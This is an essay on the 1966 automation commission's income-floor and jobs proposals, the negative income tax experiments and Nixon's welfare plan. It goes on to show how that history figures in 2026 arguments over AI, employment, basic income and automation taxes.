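He also complained that the commission relied on deficits to create jobs without asking what would happen if unions and firms responded by raising wages and prices. The government's voluntary limit on wage increases, 3.2 percent a year, was already failing. Theobald had raised much the same doubt, and the inflation of the next few years confirmed both men's concerns.

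### From Johnson's economists to Nixon's plan

Officials had taken up the negative income tax before the commission reported in February 1966. Lampman wrote a paper on it in August 1965 for the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran Johnson's war on poverty. The office's director, Sargent Shriver, recommended the tax late that year. In January 1966, the Council of Economic Advisers wrote that payments to cover part of what the poor lacked "would be the most direct approach to reducing poverty" and deserved further study.

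The commission's proposal did reach Congress afterward. When Peel revised her briefing in March 1968, she kept the commission's request for "serious study" and listed the commission among those who had recently shown interest in a guaranteed income, alongside Shriver, the Council and John Kenneth Galbraith. The briefing clearly cites the commission, but it does not show that the commission changed anyone's mind.

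In his economic report of January 1967, Johnson promised a new commission to examine proposals for guaranteeing incomes. According to the Social Security Administration's *History of SSA During the Johnson Administration 1963-1968*, he did not name its members until January 2, 1968, with the railroad chairman Ben Heineman as its head, and gave them two years. The two-year term put off any recommendation until after the presidential election.

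Congress began its own inquiry in June 1968, when a subcommittee of the Joint Economic Committee, chaired by Representative Martha Griffiths, held hearings on income maintenance. A few weeks earlier, more than 1,200 economists had signed a statement calling for a national system of income guarantees and supplements. Tobin, Lampman and Galbraith were among the organizers.

Heineman's commission reported in November 1969. It proposed a negative income tax for all poor people, run and paid for by the federal government. A family of four would be guaranteed $2,400, and payments would fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned, ending when earnings reached $4,800. The 1966 commission had put jobs first and kept the floor for those whom jobs could not help. Heineman's commission went further, clearly including the working poor and blaming poverty on forces outside people's control. It was also more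 relaxed about work. In a passage quoted by Remapping Debate, it wrote that it "may be desirable" for the elderly or "secondary family workers" to work less.

Richard Nixon had already announced his own plan in August. His Family Assistance Plan guaranteed $1,600 a year to a family of four. The payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar the family earned above $720, and ended when earnings reached $3,920. The plan covered working families but excluded people without children. Able-bodied parents, except mothers of young children, had to register for work or training, and any who refused would lose their own share of the benefit. Nixon called the plan a "national floor under incomes" but insisted that it was not a guaranteed income, because it required people to be willing to work.

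The House passed the bill in April 1970 by 243 votes to 155, but it failed in the Senate Finance Committee that November. Conservatives opposed it because it would add millions of working families to the welfare rolls. The National Welfare Rights Organization, which represented people already on the rolls, called $1,600 an insult and demanded $5,500. Senator John Williams of Delaware did particular damage with charts that combined the plan with food stamps, public housing and Medicaid. They showed that in some cities a mother who earned more could end up with less, because she would lose several benefits at once. Friedman, who had helped to make the idea respectable among Republicans, turned against the bill for a similar reason. Hazlitt had predicted that the old programs would survive beside the new one, and their overlap with it did considerable harm to the bill.

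A second version passed the House in 1971 but failed in the Senate the next year. In October 1972, Congress created a federal minimum income for old, blind or disabled people, but left families with children on the existing program.

There is no clear evidence that the 1966 report influenced the June hearings, Heineman's commission or Nixon's plan. All of them came later and dealt with the same subject, but so many people were proposing a negative income tax by then that the order of events doesn't show that the report influenced them. The shared word "floor" doesn't show it either. A group of House Democrats had proposed an income floor through a negative tax in January 1966, before the commission reported, and an advisory council on welfare wrote of "a basic floor of economic and social security" that June.

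### The experiments

Tobin and two colleagues had thought it necessary to test how a negative income tax affects work, and in 1968 the Office of Economic Opportunity began to do so. Researchers randomly assigned poor families to receive payments or to be in a control group, and compared how much the two groups worked. Guarantees and withdrawal rates varied among the families who received payments, so the researchers could also see whether a more generous plan led people to work less.

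Four experiments tested a negative income tax. According to *A Retrospective on the Negative Income Tax Experiments* (2024), the first ran from 1968 to 1972 in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, mostly with two-parent families in cities. Researchers then added one in Gary, Indiana, to study single parents, and one in rural North Carolina and Iowa. The last, in Seattle and Denver, was much larger than the others, with about 4,800 families. The main question in all four was how much less people would work.

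Hours of work declined moderately. In 1985, the economist Philip Robins combined the results of all four experiments and found that husbands worked about 5 percent fewer hours than those in the control groups, wives about 21 percent fewer and single mothers about 13 percent fewer. Husbands worked about 89 fewer hours a year, or a little over two weeks of full-time work. Few wives had full-time jobs to begin with, so their larger percentage drop amounted to about 117 hours a year.

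Supporters of a negative income tax took this as good news because few men had stopped working, contrary to what Hazlitt's example had suggested. Opponents pointed out that even a small drop in hours makes the program less effective. If a family earning $5,000 cuts its hours by 5 percent, it loses $250 in wages, and a payment of $1,000 raises its income by only $750. The numbers are consistent with both readings, and the disagreement is partly about whether a mother's spending more time at home is a loss. Heineman's commission had thought it might be a benefit.

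The experiments also had limits that were easy to overlook when researchers presented the results to Congress in the late 1970s. Most families knew that the payments would end after three to five years. Some may have kept a good job for that reason, while others may have taken time off while the payments replaced part of their lost wages, so the trials could have understated or overstated how much a permanent program would reduce work. A trial with a few hundred families in a city also cannot show how employers would respond if low-paid workers everywhere cut their hours. Employers might raise wages, which would draw some people back to work and increase the prices of the goods and services they produced. None of the trials could test Theobald's case, because they took place in an economy that still had plenty of jobs.

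A finding about marriage probably did more political harm than the figures on work. Researchers in Seattle and Denver reported that couples who received payments were more likely to separate. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had promoted the Family Assistance Plan as Nixon's adviser, said in 1978 that the result had shaken his support for a guaranteed income. In 1990 the economists Glen Cain and Douglas Wissoker reanalyzed the data and found no such effect from the negative income tax. By then Congress had long since chosen a different way to help the working poor, the earned income tax credit, which it created in 1975 and which pays nothing to a family without earnings.

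## How the proposal is used in arguments about AI and basic income

Writers returned to the commission in the 2010s, when robots and then AI revived the fear of automation. The Wilson Quarterly included it in a history of automation anxiety in 2013. Since then, people have cited the commission as a precedent for basic income and as support for public jobs. The scare that led to the commission has also become a common example of a false alarm. Many others now propose a negative income tax or a jobs program much like the commission's, but the resemblance alone does not show that they took the idea from 1966.

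### A precedent for basic income

In 2023, as politicians and technology executives met in Britain to discuss the dangers of AI, Jerry Prout compared the panic over AI with the earlier panic over automation in an essay on the history site Bunk. He called the commission's recommendations radical and listed "a basic income for all families", free public education through grade 14 and guaranteed full employment. He thought AI might require similarly bold action.

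The commission wanted every family to have a minimum income and attached no conditions to it in its summary. But "basic income" now usually means a payment to everyone, which the members did not want. They asked Congress only to study a negative income tax.

Prout's account also gives the impression that the commission's members proposed these measures because they expected mass unemployment, a forecast they had rejected in the report's first chapter. The report is therefore a good precedent for guaranteeing a minimum income in a rich country, but not for paying everyone because most jobs are expected to disappear soon.

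### A false alarm

Pethokoukis (2026), in *The 1960s Automation Freak-Out*, notes that fears of automation are again rising while unemployment is low, and suggests that worriers may be able to learn from history. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) asks how "so many clear-eyed, serious people could have been so wrong", though it adds that they were partly right. The timing helps this argument, since unemployment had fallen to 3.8 percent by the time the commission reported in February 1966, according to Conversable Economist.

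Evidence that jobs have not run out counts against Robert Theobald's argument for a guaranteed income, which assumed that they would. The commission's members expected jobs to last and still recommended an income floor, so the same evidence does not count against their proposal.

The episode is also limited as evidence about AI. The success of the commission's ten-year forecast shows that people can badly overestimate a new machine, but little can be inferred from it about a machine with different abilities.

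### Support for public jobs

The economist Bill Mitchell cited the commission in 2017 to argue for a job guarantee, which he favors over a basic income. His *Automation and full employment* credits the commission with seeing that unemployment came mainly from too little spending, and with recommending a federally funded job at the minimum wage for anyone who wanted one.

Mitchell is right about the commission's diagnosis and mostly right about its jobs proposal, although the first 500,000 positions would have been far too few to give a job to everyone who asked for one. His summary leaves out the income floor, which the members recommended alongside the jobs, so their report is weak evidence against an income guarantee.

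Elrod (2018), in *Fully Automated Luxury Socialism*, makes a similar case from the Triple Revolution memorandum, without mentioning the commission. He notes that The New York Times ran the memorandum on its front page under the headline "Guaranteed Income Asked for All, Employed or Not", and first mentioned public employment on page twenty. In his view, the 1960s left saw cash as an addition to government jobs in schools, housing, parks and transit, which would give people a purpose as well as a wage. This describes the commission better than the memorandum, which proposed public works only for the transition.

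Public jobs have many supporters in 2026. The American Prospect's *Tax AI, Create Jobs* calls for a tax on AI companies to slow job losses and pay for a jobs program like Franklin Roosevelt's. Sperling (2026), in *On AI*, objects that Silicon Valley offered basic income as a way to live with permanently higher unemployment when the goal should be full employment. The commission also put employment first, but it did not think the country had to choose between jobs and an income floor.

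### Does a floor depend on a forecast?

Some advocates say the case for basic income does not depend on AI eliminating jobs. Basic Income Earth Network's *AI Is Speeding Up the Deadline for Basic Income* (2026) argues that people need a secure income to leave abusive relationships, care for children or recover from illness, and that this was true before ChatGPT. It adds that AI makes conditional welfare less suitable because, for example, a designer may lose contracts without ever appearing unemployed. Tawil's *The AI Labor Debate* (2026) argues more generally that governments have reason to start acting now, without knowing whether AI will hollow out jobs, reshape them or create new ones.

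Poverty is reason enough for some kind of income floor. The forecast of job losses matters much more for the floor's size and financing than for whether to have one. If few people lose work, taxes on the majority's earnings can support the minority, but if most people do, the government has to find the money elsewhere.

The forecast also affects the case against a floor. An article from the Hoover Institution objects that a large basic income would ensure that millions of people never work, and that society would lose what they would have produced. Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, warn that a bigger safety net could leave millions idle. That loss is serious while employers need people, but it becomes smaller as machines become able to produce the same things.

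Bruenig (2026), in *AI could destroy the labor market*, thinks the search for new policies is unnecessary and objects to the premise that AI needs its own solution. He begins with a poll in which 54 percent of Americans wanted to deal with AI unemployment by creating good jobs and 17 percent preferred direct income support, which is roughly the commission's order of priority.

Bruenig argues that capitalist economies pay people for their labor or their capital, and at any given time many people have little of either. Children, old people and caregivers already live this way, and he says Americans move from employment to joblessness more than 60 million times a year. In his view, generous unemployment benefits, child allowances, health care and other universal programs can support all of these people, including those who lose jobs, whether to AI or to something else. If AI makes the owners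 of capital much richer, the government can tax them and own more capital itself.

Bruenig doubts that a few AI companies will capture a huge share of national income, because their customers can switch easily among some 650 models, many of them free to download. This is a reasonable argument about the profits of AI companies, but competition among them does not protect wages. If AI becomes cheap, the gains may go to the companies that buy it and to their customers, and workers may still lose.

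The programs Bruenig wants are also much better than the ones the United States has. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that benefit claims in 2026 have not risen along with unemployment, and that researchers blame the different rules in each state. Unemployment insurance normally requires a record of past wages, so it does little for a graduate who never gets a first job. Bruenig's package would help such people through other programs, but Congress would have to build much of the welfare state that the commission asked for in 1966.

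### Employment in 2026

The evidence that people are already losing jobs to AI is mixed. In May, the Economic Policy Institute (2026) described direct studies of AI's effect on young graduates and programmers as "fairly neutral". It suspected some "AI-washing", in which companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Company statements are therefore a poor guide to how many jobs AI has eliminated. More than 100,000 American technology workers lost their jobs in 2025, and employers cited AI as a main reason in more than half of the cases.

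Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, finds the wider economy "almost remarkably unchanged". Imas and two colleagues predict that AI will probably affect wages before employment. If so, unemployment figures would not show the first losses, and unemployment insurance would not cover them. A negative income tax would partly offset a pay cut, but only for people whose earnings fell below the break-even point.

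### Would higher demand still create jobs?

The commission's main answer to automation was to keep spending high. Under its accounting rule, if AI raised output per hour by 10 percent a year and the labor force grew by half a percent, output would have to grow by about 10.5 percent a year to hold unemployment steady. AI might well make such growth possible, but companies might not need people to produce the extra output.

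Suppose a person does a task for $100 and a machine can do it for $30. A company with more orders will then use more machines, and people can keep the work only by accepting about $30. Higher spending helps them if it also creates work that machines cannot do cheaply. In the past it usually did, and the commission relied on this. If machines could do nearly everything, policies to raise spending would mostly increase demand for machines, and people would be in the position of Leontief's horses.

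Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) distinguishes using AI to produce the same output with fewer people from using it to do more with the same number. It urges companies to retrain people and redesign junior jobs, but accepts that retraining and job matching may not restore full employment if AI can replace most labor.

Public employment would survive longer, because a government can hire people even when machines are cheaper. But the commission defended its 5.3 million public jobs by arguing that the work needed doing. If a machine could do a person's $100 job for $30, the government would be spending the other $70 to give that person a job. Voters might think that worth paying, particularly if they share Elrod's belief that people need work for more than its income.

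### DeepMind's case for a negative income tax

Google DeepMind's 2026 paper *Economic Policy for AGI* compares 24 labor, welfare and tax policies. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the mental work people do. The paper considers futures ranging from mild disruption to an economy that hardly needs human labor, and uses an automated system of several agents to evaluate the policies. It recommends a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy.

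In decision theory, regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result available in the circumstances. A least-regret policy does tolerably well in all possible futures, though it may not be the best in any one of them. In a companion essay of the same name, Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies for their effects on welfare and democratic power, their feasibility, and how well they would last in different scenarios.

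A negative income tax suits this approach because payments rise automatically as earnings fall. With a guarantee of $20,000 and a 50 percent withdrawal rate, a worker earning $60,000 receives nothing. If AI cuts the worker's pay to $30,000, the payment is $5,000, and if the job disappears, it is $20,000. If nobody earned anything, everyone would receive the full guarantee, and the scheme would become a basic income without a new law.

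The automated evaluation is weaker support. It can apply the same criteria to every policy, but its results depend on those criteria and on the agents' judgment. Unlike the experiments of the 1970s, it does not measure how people behave.

A negative income tax would also cost the most when there were few wages left to tax. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes basic income as expensive and possibly harmful to work and productivity, but perhaps necessary if machines do nearly all the work. Taxing capital owners to pay for it would probably require international cooperation, since they could otherwise move their capital abroad. Trammell and Ho write in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that capital's share of income could rise greatly even if many well-paid jobs remain. A floor tied to the poverty line would then leave people further and further behind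 capital owners.

One remedy is to make the payment grow with total output or the stock of capital. *Redistributive Policies* shows that this partly cancels a tax on capital. For example, suppose capital earns 10 percent a year and the government taxes those earnings at 30 percent, collecting 3 cents a year per dollar of capital. If it also pays households 1 cent a year for every dollar of capital in the economy, the net tax on households as a group is 2 cents per dollar, or 20 percent of the earnings.

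### The layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) revives part of the Triple Revolution committee's argument in mathematical form. A company that replaces workers keeps the savings, but the workers then spend less, and most of the lost sales fall on other companies. Each company therefore automates more than is good for companies as a whole, even if every manager can see what is happening.

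In their example, a worker costs $100 per task and a machine costs $30, so automating a task saves $70. Displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost income through new jobs or benefits, so they lose $70 per task. They spend half of their income on the industry's products, so each automated task reduces the industry's sales by $35. With seven equal companies, the one that automates bears only $5 of this loss.

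Automating a task also has an integration cost, which rises because each further task is harder to hand over to a machine. A company keeps automating until this cost reaches $65, which is its $70 saving minus its $5 share of the lost sales. The seven companies together would do better to stop at $35, because their combined share of the lost sales is $35.

A basic income does not change this calculation. In the model, workers receive the same basic income before and after they lose their jobs, so each lost job still reduces sales by the same amount. A tax of $30 on each automated task makes every company face the full cost. Replacing more of the lost income also narrows the gap, as the third row below shows for a replacement rate of 60 percent.

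| Policy | Companies stop at an integration cost of | Best stopping point for all companies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $65 | $35 | $30 |
| Basic income | $65 | $35 | $30 |
| 60 percent of lost income replaced | $67 | $50 | $17 |
| Automation tax of $30 | $35 | $35 | $0 |

Income replacement does not slow automation here. It makes automation less damaging to sales, so more of it becomes worthwhile.

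In a reply, *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*, the basic income campaigner Scott Santens objects that the model finds no effect on behavior because it assumes basic income cannot have one. He argues that a secure income would help people to retrain, start businesses and wait for better jobs, and so recover more of what they lost. He is right that the result follows from the assumption, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas themselves warn against treating it as a judgment on every design. But waiting for a better job also means going longer without wages. Santens cites research on Alaska's annual dividend, which found no effect on total employment and a small rise in part-time work. This eases the worry that people would give up work, but it does not show that those who lose their jobs find better ones.

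He could make a stronger reply based on the tax system. Under a negative income tax with a $30 guarantee and a 50 percent withdrawal rate, the worker in the example gets nothing while earning $100 and $30 after losing the job. The payment replaces part of the lost wage, so it narrows the gap. A basic income of $30 does the same if a worker earning $100 pays $30 in tax to finance it, because the worker stops paying that tax after losing the job. In either case, the extra money has to come from owners or government borrowing, because if other workers pay, their spending falls too.

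The model cannot show whether the commission's demand policy would work, because it assumes that each company produces a fixed amount unless AI raises its productivity. Extra spending in the model therefore raises prices and profits without creating any jobs. The commission, by contrast, expected companies to hire more people when they had more customers.

Santens and the two economists also disagree about the purpose of a tax. The economists want it to slow automation to the level that is best for all companies, while Santens wants automation to go as fast as it safely can and the tax to pay for a dividend. A tax designed to correct the layoff trap would be an unreliable way to fund the dividend, because the correct rate would fall from $30 a task toward zero as displaced workers recovered more of their income. Santens would therefore draw on other sources, including taxes on land and financial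 transactions and a rule that public companies give new shares worth about 1.5 percent a year to a national fund.
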